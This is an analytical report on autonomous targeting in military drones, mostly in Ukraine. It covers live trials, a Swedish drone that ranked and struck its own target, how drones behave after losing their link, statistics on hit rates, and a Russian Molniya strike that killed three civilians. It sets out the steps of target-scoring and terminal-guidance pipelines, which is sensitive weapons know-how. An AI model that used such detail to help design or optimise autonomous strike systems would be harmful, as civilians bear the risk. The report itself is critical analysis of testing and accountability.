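The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes the largest of the recent live tests, which the ministry ran with Brave1, the country's defence innovation cluster. The press reported the trial in September 2026. Seven companies entered multirotor drones with automatic guidance. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and then hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits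 to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for procurement.

The trial tested terminal guidance, not target selection. The ministry says a human still decides whether to strike, and *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026), from the Czech news site První zprávy, adds that the operator decides when to switch on the autonomous mode. The ministry does not report any jamming or say that anyone turned off the radios. It also mentions no civilian vehicles, decoys or surrendering soldiers.

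Within those limits the scenario was sensible, because it covered the stretch where jamming is most likely. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would take about 25 seconds to cover 500 metres, so a system that passed could probably continue an attack through a short period of jamming, as long as the jamming affected only the link. But the target vehicle could drive up beside a bus in those 25 seconds, and the published pass mark gave no credit for breaking off the attack if that happened.

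Every maker faced the same task and the same pass mark, and the ministry calls this the first large test of the technology run that way. One maker failed, so passing was not automatic. The trial is much more useful than seven separate company demonstrations for a buyer deciding which products to examine further.

### How little six passes in seven establish

Six of the seven makers (86%) passed, but the ministry did not publish how many attacks hit their targets. If every team flew all three attempts, the six that passed scored 12 to 18 hits between them, and the seventh scored one at most. The total was therefore 12 to 19 hits in 21 attempts, a hit rate of 57% to 90%.

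Even the exact number would leave a lot of doubt, because there were so few attempts. Suppose all the drones had the same probability *h* of hitting on each attempt. The probability that a maker passes, by getting at least two hits in three attempts, is then 3*h*² − 2*h*³. The table shows how often exactly six of the seven makers would pass for different values of *h*.

| Hit rate per attempt | Chance that one maker passes | Chance that exactly six of seven pass |
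|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 60% | 65% | 18% |
| 70% | 78% | 35% |
| 80% | 90% | 38% |
| 90% | 97% | 17% |

Drones that miss four times in ten would produce the Ukrainian result about as often as drones that miss once in ten. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the result, runs from 42% to more than 99% for the share of makers that would pass. That corresponds to a hit rate of about 45% to 96% per attempt. The real uncertainty is greater, since the makers surely differed from each other and were not a random sample of the companies in the field.

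A drone's hit rate on a range also differs from its hit rate in war because the mix of conditions differs. Suppose a drone hits 90% of the time over open ground and 50% of the time in smoke or among trees. If testers fly it only over open ground, they will report 90%. If seven in ten of its attacks in war happen in smoke or among trees, it will hit 62% of the time. The range figure can also be too low, because crews at the front may save the guidance system for easy targets. An enemy will also disguise its vehicles, whereas the targets on a range are undisguised.

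The error that matters most for civilians is hitting the wrong target. A drone can do this with perfect guidance, for example by locking on to a farmer's lorry and hitting it squarely. A drone that loses track of a troop carrier and crashes in a field fails the test but may harm nobody. Testers can count hits on lorries only if they put lorries on the range. Even then, the result would carry over to war only if the drone met a similar mix of lorries and troop carriers there.

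### A Swedish drone that ranked its own targets

A Swedish test went further than the Ukrainian one because software selected the target. According to the full headline of Amir's TechRadar report, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), the drone relied on a human-drawn map. The test took place in January 2026, and the report appeared that September. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), a small BAE Systems drone with Scaleout software flew over a snowy test range and detected several objects. It rated an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive.

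People had defined the mission and set its limits, and someone pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by throughout but never stepped in. This made the drone an operator-supervised autonomous weapon working inside engagement limits, with a human on the loop. The connection to the drone stayed up for the whole exercise, so the test did not show what the drone would do with the link cut. It would plausibly have done the same, since the software apparently did not need the pilot.

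Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) gives a fuller account of how such a drone decides. It names a different aircraft and different target vehicles, so it may describe another flight, though at the same Swedish site, Karlskoga. The software works roughly as follows:

1. It detects and classifies objects in the camera picture, with a confidence for each.
2. It estimates where each object is on the ground, and improves the estimate by averaging over many pictures.
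3. It gives every detected object a weighted score and ranks them. The one with the highest score becomes the selected target.
4. If the target disappears from view, the drone flies to the place where it last saw it and goes on looking.
5. When it finds the target again with enough confidence, it closes in.

The ranking changes as new objects come into view, so the drone can switch to a more valuable target during the mission without asking anyone. The person who starts the mission therefore approves a scoring formula and a set of limits, and may not know which vehicle the drone will attack. This is the scoring method described earlier, except that a ranking only compares the candidates with each other. Some object always ranks first, even if every object on the list is a civilian vehicle that the software has mistaken for a target. To prevent an attack in that case, the designers need to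 set a separate minimum score below which the drone does not attack.

Scaleout's figures cover how accurately the software locates objects and how quickly it reacts. Estimates from a single picture were off by 0.5% to 5%, and the averaged position was within one or two metres of the true one. That is impressive at −18 °C and in fog that the company says caused problems for the recognition models. But the software can locate a vehicle to within a metre and still be wrong about whose it is. Scaleout doesn't report the number of flights or how often the software misclassified something, and it mentions no decoys, civilians or people surrendering.

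The company says the drone's record of the last sighting provides a basis for deciding whether to continue a pursuit, but it describes no flight in which the drone gave up. It also says the pursuit involved no operator in the loop and no network connection, whereas InternetUA reports an unbroken connection. The accounts could describe different flights, or the drone could have had a working link that its targeting software never used. There is little outside confirmation. InternetUA notes that BAE Systems Bofors did not mention the hit in its press release on the three-day event.

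The demonstration shows that a drone can pick one target from several within a boundary. Whether the boundary protects anyone depends on how well the people who draw it know what is inside. An area limit is therefore most reliable on a test range, where the organisers placed everything themselves.

### Where people approved the attack

Other recent tests needed fewer people but kept a person in the decision. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026) describes trials in Wales of eight quadcopters that British companies had developed in four months. Two flew ahead to scan the ground while the others tracked targets. The drones picked the targets, and a human approved the strikes.

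In Florida, on 13 January 2026, a single operator assigned targets to three drones and authorised the attacks, after which each drone hit a separate target. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026) bases this on a press release from Auterion, which supplied the technology. Three hits in three attempts is even weaker evidence about a hit rate than the Ukrainian result, because drones that hit only half the time would still hit all three targets in one test out of eight, on average.

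Jamming would affect the two designs differently. In Wales, jamming the link before the go-ahead should have stopped the attack, if the software really did require approval. In Florida the approval came first, so jamming the link afterwards would have left the drones heading for their targets and the operator unable to recall them. An army that wants its drones to work under jamming therefore has a reason to prefer the Florida sequence, and to move the approval earlier and earlier.

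Ground vehicles have usually had to wait for orders. Osborn's *Army Robot Vehicles Call for Fires in Test, Attack Targets* describes an older US Army experiment in which four converted M113 armoured carriers scouted ahead while the soldiers controlling them stayed under cover. The robots called for artillery fire, but they fired their own weapons only when people told them to. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the Army's work on new combat vehicles, called the network one of the greatest challenges, since a robot may lose its connection when it drives into a gully or around the corner of a building. A robot cut off this way could neither attack nor fire back, because it could not receive the order to fire.

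### Tests of evasion, return and defence

In July, the American defence company L3Harris (2026) reported the clearest recent test of avoiding danger, which involved no attack. It said it had flown its Green Wolf aircraft with software from Shield AI. Unmanned aircraft detected and analysed electromagnetic threats on a live range, and the software then sent the aircraft that followed through a safe zone without human input. In March, L3Harris (2026) had described a simulated version of the test that included a drone acting as a communications relay.

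The July flight showed that software can decide to go around a threat, but it is little evidence of how an aircraft would act when cut off from its team, because the link was in use. The method depends on one aircraft warning the others through a shared network. If a jammer had silenced the network, the aircraft behind would have needed to sense the threat themselves. L3Harris does not give the number of runs or mention decoy transmitters, which an enemy could use to steer aircraft away from whatever it wanted to protect. The flight involved no choice of target, so the question of civilians hardly came up.

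Defence Industry Europe's *Brave1 tests FPV bomber drones for electronic warfare resistance and operational performance* describes a test in which fourteen drones had to fly ten kilometres through real jamming, drop a munition on a target and return to base. Several completed the whole task. The test was meant to measure resistance to jamming, so a drone did best if its link survived, and the results don't measure how well a drone behaves after losing its link. Flying home after an attack also doesn't require a drone to decide that it should not attack.

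Unmanned aircraft are getting better at flying without outside help. In January 2026, SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, brought 13 European teams to a Bundeswehr site in Erding to fly aircraft without satellite navigation or human control. This was not a combat test, but an aircraft must be able to navigate in those conditions to retreat reliably.

Some interceptors built to stop other drones can operate without a data link. Quwa's *Nordic Air Defence Demonstrates Radio-Silent K100XR Drone Interceptor* (2026) describes a half-kilogram Swedish interceptor for which the link is optional. Its maker says the system detected and engaged target drones in front of journalists. A Ukrainian system from MaXon Systems gives the operator a larger role, according to První zprávy. The operator reportedly picks the incoming drone and orders the attack, the system carries out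 most of the remaining steps, and the operator can cancel at any time. Cancelling requires a working link, and losing that option carries some risk even in defence against drones, because an interceptor that mistakes a friendly or civilian aircraft for an attacker could kill people.

### Scoring a decision not to attack

None of these organisations has published pass marks or results in which a vehicle gets credit for holding its fire. This is understandable, since manufacturers want to show hits and buyers want weapons that work, but it means that the public evidence about attack, retreat and defence is nearly all about attack.

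Testers could measure restraint with existing technology. They could switch off the radio, fly drones with dummy warheads past civilian vehicles, decoys and mannequins with raised arms, and count how often the drones attacked. Rare mistakes take many runs to find. If a drone made no wrong attack in 21 runs, the number of attempts available in the Brave1 trial, its true error rate could still be as high as 13% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 runs without a mistake, and the result would apply only to the kinds of vehicle, weather and behaviour tested. The testers would also have to report hits on real targets under the same settings, since a drone that never attacked anything would make no wrong attacks.

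Software updates make it even harder to keep such evidence current. Scaleout describes a system in which units retrain the recognition software on what they see in the field and send the new version to whole swarms of drones. This helps when the enemy changes its camouflage, but a drone may then go into combat with software that nobody has tested in those 299 runs.

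## Combat records of vehicles that lost contact

Attack drones in Ukraine routinely lose contact because of enemy jamming. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian team that flew first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot wearing video goggles steers into the target. By his count, enemy jamming caused 31% of the team's sorties to fail. Ukrainian jamming caused about another 3% to fail, and interference from other drones at least 3% more.

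The signal also faded near the ground, behind hills and buildings. Pilots sometimes responded by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and hoping momentum would carry it there. So even before drones had software to steer them, they were finishing attacks with nobody in control, though not very precisely.

### How an attack passes from pilot to machine

Terminal guidance does the same job with a camera and a small computer. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described several such systems in March 2025 in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. One of the most widely used, according to drone manufacturers, was VGI-9. An attack with it goes roughly like this:

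1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area by hand, watching live video. If jamming disrupts the signal on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode, which holds height, speed and direction until the drone comes out on the other side.
2. The pilot searches for a target and confirms it by eye.
3. The pilot switches on the lock. The software now follows the target and steers the drone towards it.
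4. If the link holds, the pilot can still make small corrections. If it drops, the drone carries on alone.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video of what one pilot saw during an attack, which Russian forces reportedly intercepted. The signal dropped out several times early on. At 56 seconds the screen showed that the drone was waiting for the pilot to confirm a target, and by 62 seconds the message had changed from "Aim" to "Attacking". If the link had failed permanently before the pilot confirmed a target, the drone would have had nothing to pursue.

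The pilot therefore still decides where to search, what to attack and when to lock on. Once the drone has locked on and lost its link, the pilot cannot reverse any of these decisions. Even with a working link, the pilot may only be able to make small corrections after lock-on, since CSIS mentions these but no command to abort.

Locking on early protects the attack from jamming but lengthens the time when nobody can stop it. CSIS reports that Russian jammers around valuable equipment reach about 200 to 300 metres, and that recognition software that once worked at 300 metres now works at about one kilometre in combat. At 20 metres a second, a drone flies alone for 15 seconds if it loses its link 300 metres from the target, and for 50 seconds if it loses it a kilometre away. In 50 seconds, a lorry doing 50 km/h can travel almost 700 metres, perhaps from an empty road into a village.

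Sometimes the attack itself breaks the link. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Raid regiment and a former drone operator, told Business Insider in August 2026 that many Ukrainian drones now have a target lock, according to a summary of the interview on the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal (Babych, 2026). One is the Hornet, an American-made fixed-wing attack drone linked to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. A steep dive or sharp turn can break that connection, and the Hornet then finishes the attack without further commands. Zhluktenko stressed that the operator still chooses the target. But if a dive can cut the operator off, it would be prudent to assume that an attack cannot be called off once the drone has locked on.

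In June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine launched drones from lorries hidden near Russian air bases. Babych writes that after losing their signal the drones continued along programmed routes and hit their designated targets. For those drones, people made the last decision when they planned the routes and targets, which was a form of prior authorisation.

Policy can determine whether a person has to confirm the target. An officer in the Azov corps of Ukraine's National Guard told The War Zone, in *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, that the software on his unit's drones could recognise and attack a target without an operator, but the unit's policy was that the operator decided. Such a policy is harder to follow when the link is lost, because an operator without video cannot confirm the target.

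Accounts of this war cover how drones finish attacks much more than how they break them off. A drone that loses its lock may do something unsafe. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes video from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, veered away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, told CEPA, another Washington think tank, that trees can confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles. His operators therefore double-check the locks, which they can do only while they have video.

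### What the CSIS figures rest on

The best-known estimate of how much guidance helps also comes from Bondar's study, which says that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Bondar supports these figures by reporting that several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed they were correct. The study doesn't give the number of attacks the figures cover or break them down by target, weather or unit. People who fly these drones every day may well have a good sense of how often they hit, but the figures are still shared impressions, partly from an industry that sells the technology.

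The improvement also depends heavily on the success rate without guidance. CSIS says that guidance makes success three to four times more likely, which fits an unguided rate of 20%. From 10%, it would be seven to eight times more likely. The study also reports that highly skilled pilots hit 30–50% of the time without guidance, so their gain would be 1.4 to 2.7 times. Pilots cited in UAS Vision's *Kyiv’s Drone Suppliers Ramp Up Production of Cheap EW-Proof Computer-Guided Drones* in late 2024 estimated that about one manually flown FPV drone in five hit its target.

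| Source | What the figure covers | Share of hits |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Most manual missions with small, cheap drones | 10–15% |
| UAS Vision | Manual FPV attacks, according to pilots | About 20% |
| CSIS | Manual missions by highly skilled pilots | 30–50% |
| Jajcay | Sorties his team flew | 43% |
| Jajcay | The same, plus missions the team had to decline | 20–30% |
| CSIS | Attacks with autonomous navigation | 70–80% |

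Jajcay's figures come from a tally, though of only one team's missions. His success rate falls from 43% to between 20% and 30% when he includes the missions that weather, faults or interference ruled out. The figures also allow a rough check of the CSIS estimate. If guidance had turned every sortie that his team lost to enemy jamming into a hit, the rate would have risen from 43% to 74%, which is within the CSIS range. But guidance can't produce a hit if the drone loses contact before the pilot has found a target. If half the jammed sorties lost contact that early, the rate would have been about 59%.

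The CSIS estimate may also exclude drones that failed before engaging a target, since it is given as a rate of target engagement. Suppose that 60% of launched drones lock onto a target and 75% of those hit it. The success rate is then 75% per lock but 45% per launch, and both figures are accurate.

### From "raw" technology to mass use

In June 2025, three months after the CSIS study, the Institute for the Study of War gave a much less favourable assessment, finding that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI-equipped drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested drones with machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw". He said that crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target to use machine vision, that the drones had trouble following moving vehicles, and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres.

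The two assessments are largely compatible. Bondar's interviewees described how well guidance worked when crews used it, while the Institute for the Study of War focused mainly on how reliable and widespread it was. CSIS itself reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about one in 200 of the nearly two million drones of all kinds it built that year. The difficulty of getting within range, which the manufacturer complained about, would also explain how guidance could have a high success rate per lock but a poor one per launch.

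Ukraine now uses AI-guided drones on a large scale, so earlier doubts about scale are out of date. In September 2025, Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025) reported on an FPV drone with built-in terminal guidance that cost only 18,500 hryvnias, or about $448. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the large-scale use of AI on short-range FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to the spring of 2026. A defence source quoted by Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, said in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. The technology has also improved. In the Brave1 trial, six of seven makers passed a test that required locking on to a moving vehicle from at least 500 metres.

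When Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced the trial's results, it also said that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the beginning of 2026. It gave no starting number, so the current number of strikes can't be calculated from this claim.

A tenfold rise in hits can come mostly from more attacks, with only a modest gain in each drone's accuracy. For example, hits would rise tenfold if crews flew eight times as many guided attacks and their hit rate rose from 60% to 75%. The number of attacks did grow. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that strikes beyond 20 kilometres had quadrupled between February and April, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

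For *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*, Okunev (2026) spent several days with a crew from the Omega special forces. The deputy commander for unmanned systems in the crew's detachment, call sign Chicago, said the detachment now made as many successful strikes in a day as it used to make in a week. He attributed the increase to the Hornet and also to better tactics, more experienced crews, closer work with intelligence units and faster decisions.

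Units also have a reason to report guided hits. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine just put AI into its FPV drones* says that soldiers who use one model of guided drone earn extra points, which they can exchange for equipment on a marketplace run by Brave1. One point is worth about $242. The scheme probably encourages both real use of guidance and generous reporting, and the total doesn't show how much of the increase comes from each.

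The tenfold figure is good evidence that AI guidance has become common, but it cannot show how many drones finished an attack after losing contact. A strike can count as AI-guided even if the operator had clear video until the last second.

### Mistakes leave little trace

When a drone loses its video link before impact, its operator doesn't see what it hits. A second drone may be watching, as in some of the Azov corps' attacks. Otherwise the crew may have only the last picture from before the link failed, which shows the target they intended. Evidence is therefore likely to be scarcest for attacks in which nobody could intervene.

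Successes are much easier to see than failures. European Security & Defence's *Beyond the drone line* (2025) notes that FPV drones are ideally suited to producing strike videos, which make easy propaganda. Units have no similar reason to publish videos of mistakes, such as a drone hitting a tractor. Chicago told Okunev that both sides also inflate their successes.

None of the totals above comes with a count of wrong hits, and there could be many even if the rate is low. If 1% of 10,000 Hornets hit a vehicle that was not a lawful target, that would be 100 wrong hits in three months. The true share could be much lower or much higher.

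Targets are difficult to identify in the campaign against Russian supply lines. The Azov officer explained that supplies travel by lorry far behind the front and by car closer to it. One system that Bondar describes can recognise civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and artillery. But a correctly recognised minivan could be carrying ammunition or a family, so identification depends heavily on what the operator knows about the road and its traffic.

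Cheap drones may also leave less time to check targets. Okunev contrasts the Hornet with scarcer, more expensive drones, which need days of planning and target verification for a single launch. Hornet crews can patrol a supply route continuously and attack what they find. This is a large part of the drone's military value, but it leaves the checking of targets to an operator with a cursor and a video feed that may cut out, rather than to planners before launch.

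Russian drivers have responded by painting lorries with black and white stripes to confuse the recognition software. The Omega crew implied that the paint doesn't work, but they would probably do so even if it did. If it does work, a drone searching by itself might ignore a striped military lorry and target an unstriped civilian one behind it.

### Fibre-optic cables and other ways to stay in contact

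Both armies have also tried to prevent link loss. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable that carries commands and video. Because the link doesn't use radio, jammers and hills don't block it. The pilot can watch the target until impact and turn the drone away if a civilian appears. Jajcay writes that such a drone can land beside a road and wait several hours for a vehicle while its operator stays connected.

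A fibre-optic drone's cable can snag on obstacles, or tangle if the drone circles a target or doubles back. In 2025 a drone with ten kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one of similar range, and several pilots whom Jajcay knew resisted using the cabled drones. According to Euromaidan Press, a fibre-optic drone stops working if its cable is cut, whereas a drone with terminal guidance can finish its attack after losing the signal. The fibre-optic drone's dependence on its cable is therefore also a safeguard for people near the target.

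Fibre-optic control has spread along with AI guidance. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. A year earlier, the founder of The Fourth Law, which makes guidance modules, had told Ukrainska Pravda that most front-line drones would have AI guidance within six to nine months. That prediction can hardly have come true for the National Guard unless many of its fibre-optic drones also have AI guidance. The National Guard still seems to prefer a cable where the range allows it, although Axe argues that AI has largely solved the jamming problem.

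Crews use satellites to reach targets 200 kilometres away, which is too far for cables. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes the Zozulia, a heavy attack drone that operators can fly from a control room anywhere in Ukraine. *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that Russia has fitted some of its long-range attack drones with cameras and mesh networks, in which each drone can relay signals for the others. These methods keep a person involved over much greater distances, but any of them can fail in the last seconds of an attack.

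A working link lets an operator call off an attack but does not ensure that they will. The Institute for the Study of War later pointed out that FPV pilots can see exactly what they are about to hit and should in theory be better able to spare civilians. Yet Russian pilots have attacked civilians so often in southern Ukraine that people call it a "human safari", and a UN inquiry concluded that these attacks amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity. Losing the link removes the chance to call off an attack, but that chance protects civilians only if the operator would use it.

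The operator's attention is also limited. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that one unit has assigned a whole bombing raid to a single pilot. A pilot who divides their attention equally among five aircraft has 12 seconds a minute for each, so four can be unwatched at any moment even when every link is working.

### Ground vehicles and boats

Armed unmanned ground vehicles have mostly been driven remotely. The best-documented case of one losing its link is the Uran-9, a 12-tonne vehicle with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles, which Russia tested in Syria. In April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, described its faults unusually frankly at a conference in St Petersburg. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* reported his account in English.

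Operators were supposed to control the Uran-9 from several kilometres away, but among low buildings in a war zone they managed only 300 to 500 metres, according to the American Foreign Policy Council. They lost control of the vehicle 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Without the number of hours driven, these 19 failures can't be turned into a rate.

It is not known what the Uran-9 did in the meantime. UNITED24 Media's *From hype to humiliation* says the vehicle has some limited ability to act alone after losing the signal, and even to find and engage enemies without manual direction. But Task & Purpose, an American military news site, noted that it was unclear what "loss of control" meant, so the vehicle may have just stopped. Later in 2018, an industry source told Jane's that the Uran-9 had performed very well in Syria, but Task & Purpose flatly rejected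 this claim. Anisimov's account is more credible, because he worked for the ministry developing the weapon and had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

Ukraine has since used ground robots much more heavily. In December 2024, dozens of them attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, together with FPV drones and without infantry. Some fired machine guns and others cleared mines. Bondar describes this as the first fully unmanned operation of the war, but people controlled the robots remotely throughout, including when the surviving robots returned behind Ukrainian lines. At the time, Ukrainian companies had not yet tackled autonomous navigation for land or sea vehicles.

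Ukraine's Third Army Corps has said that one of its machine-gun robots defended a front-line position for about 45 days, while a crew operated it remotely and regularly brought it back for ammunition and maintenance. If the robot had lost its link, target lock would not have helped much, because it works on a target that an operator has already chosen and a defending robot has to wait for people who have not yet appeared. Without contact, the robot would have to either hold its fire and let them past, or decide for itself whether they were enemy soldiers, civilians or men trying to surrender.

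By August 2026, according to Mukhina, Ukraine was building autonomy into ground robots as well as drones so that one operator could run several. Crews are also sending robots to places that soldiers can't easily reach, though such missions aren't evidence that the robots make independent decisions. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Pulls Off First-of-Its-Kind Drone Assault Across Dnipro* reports that in November marines used an aerial drone to carry an explosive robot over the Dnipro, where it destroyed a position used by Russian drone operators.

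Ukrainian military intelligence says that its armed Magura boats shot down a Russian helicopter in December 2024 and fighter aircraft in May 2025. Operators steered the boats remotely and chose the targets. The heat-seeking missiles then homed in by themselves, so they could finish an attack even if the boat lost its link.

Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes an earlier attack, in 2022, in which Ukrainian sea drones lost their Starlink connection as they approached the Russian fleet off Crimea and washed ashore without attacking or returning to base. Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered the coverage switched off, but later corrected this, saying it had never been active there.

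### Defence and failed returns

A machine can defend against drones more easily than it can hold a crossroads, because the operator can pick out the incoming aircraft in advance. The MaXon interceptor system works this way. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Next-generation interceptors* that it has passed combat tests against Shahed-type attack drones in the Kharkiv region. The ministry says the system automates 95% of the steps in an interception, which is different from the share of Shaheds brought down.

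The clearest public case of a large combat aircraft failing to return is Russia's S-70 Okhotnik, a stealthy jet-powered drone that had been in development for about ten years. Russia shot down its own S-70 on 5 October 2024. The aircraft had flown uncontrolled into Ukrainian territory, according to RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024). Kostina and Kizilov (2024), in *UK Defence Intelligence comments on Russia downing its own latest drone*, report the British assessment that the Russians had lost control of it. Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, concludes from footage that Russia was apparently using the S-70 on combat missions by then.

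It is not publicly known whether the S-70 had a return procedure that failed, or a fault left it unable to follow one. The Russians could stop it because a crewed fighter was close enough to shoot it down. They could hardly stop thousands of small drones this way.

The public record contains almost no successful withdrawals after link loss. Most vehicles in this war are one-way weapons. Reusable bombers have more reason to return, but a system that The Fourth Law was testing in early 2025 would need a working link to do so, because the pilot was to take back control after the bomb dropped and fly the aircraft home. The company hoped that later versions would complete the whole trip, including the attack, without a pilot.

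## Reported cases of drones that chose their own targets

Drones that finish an attack on their own after an operator chooses the target are now common in Ukraine. Reports of drones that picked the target themselves are much rarer, and most come from one side of a war or from someone in the drone business. These drones mostly seem to have flown without a communications link on purpose, at least by the time they began to search, rather than losing it partway through a mission.

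### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small, cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. It hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August the New York Times reported that, according to Ukrainian officers and investigators, software on the drone had chosen the final target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

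Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a detailed summary of the Times report, explains how the investigators think these drones work:

1. Before launch, an operator programs the drone to fly to a target such as a petrol station.
2. On the way, the drone can use stored images of the terrain to stay on course.
3. As it gets close, the software looks for objects it has learned to recognise, such as propane tanks, and picks one to hit.

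This drone never reached a tank. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), it failed to get around a block of flats. The software apparently did not select the three people as targets, and there is no sign that it detected them. They died because the drone flew into the building and nobody could steer it. Piloted drones also crash, but a pilot with working video might have turned this one away.

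The investigators examined wreckage from this drone and from other Molniyas that had struck the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could have steered them. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent out radio signals. Its wreckage contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia, which costs a few hundred dollars and can run image recognition. The computer's memory was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could read the terrain images and the code, which showed what kinds of object the software had been trained to recognise and attack.

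Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its products, and said that it does not sell them in Russia but cannot track resales. The descriptions of the code, however, all come from the Ukrainian side.

The accounts also disagree about which drone the readable memory came from. Meduza attributes it to the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report, attributes it to drones that did not explode, which would exclude the fatal one. Meduza notes that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the Times article, although officials showed the reporters two other drones. If the Norwegian version is right, investigators inferred what the fatal drone's software did from other drones of the same type. That inference is reasonable, but the fatal drone may have run a different version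 of the software, because Russia had been testing these drones in the city since May and testers tend to fly several versions.

### How much the software chose

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Whether they are right depends on what the operator entered before launch. If the operator picked this petrol station and the software only decided whether to hit a tank or a pump, a person selected the target. But if the operator gave only a rough location and the software would have attacked any propane tank it found, the software selected the target.

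Meduza describes the programmed destination as specific, while Tu.no calls it approximate. None of the published accounts covers what the drone would have done at a station with no tanks. If it would have flown on and attacked gas cylinders behind a restaurant, it was choosing targets in the full sense.

People plainly chose petrol stations as a type of target. Russia was attacking them across Ukraine with several kinds of drone, and it used the Molniya's software in that campaign. *Russia's new target* (Paton Walsh, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports a Ukrainian count of more than 200 petrol stations hit in June and July. Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor counted 54 strikes on stations in her city in the 24 days to 27 July, which killed four people. The 6 July strike falls within that period, so it probably accounts for three of those deaths. Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, also published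 video of nine strikes on stations in other regions.

Local air defence officials told the Times that the autonomous tests had concentrated on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices. The officials said they did not know why. One possible reason is that pumps and tanks stand still and look much the same from one station to the next, which makes them easy targets for testing recognition software.

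Russian sources provide little to compare with this. Aleksei Leonkov, a Russian military commentator, told the news site Lenta in September that AI helps Molniya drones operate effectively. His comment supports the claim that some Molniyas carry AI, but it isn't evidence about whether a person or the drone chose the target on 6 July.

### The Molniya without an antenna, and the V2U

Five days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, announced that a Molniya with no control antenna had attacked an important site in Ukraine. According to InternetUA, it carried only a camera and a computer. Beskrestnov called this a bad sign and predicted that navigation, the search for targets and the attack would all become fully autonomous. He didn't claim that this drone had found the site by itself, and a drone that followed stored terrain images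 to fixed coordinates would have looked the same. The reports of his statement mention no victims.

Beskrestnov had seen the same arrangement on the V2U, a Russian attack drone that has probably been in service since February 2025. He thought Russia was using it to train a neural network. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says this could be right if the Russians recover the drones or get the data back some other way. A one-way drone with no transmitter sends back no data. A second drone could film the damage, but the footage would show only what the first one hit, not what its software had mistaken for a target.

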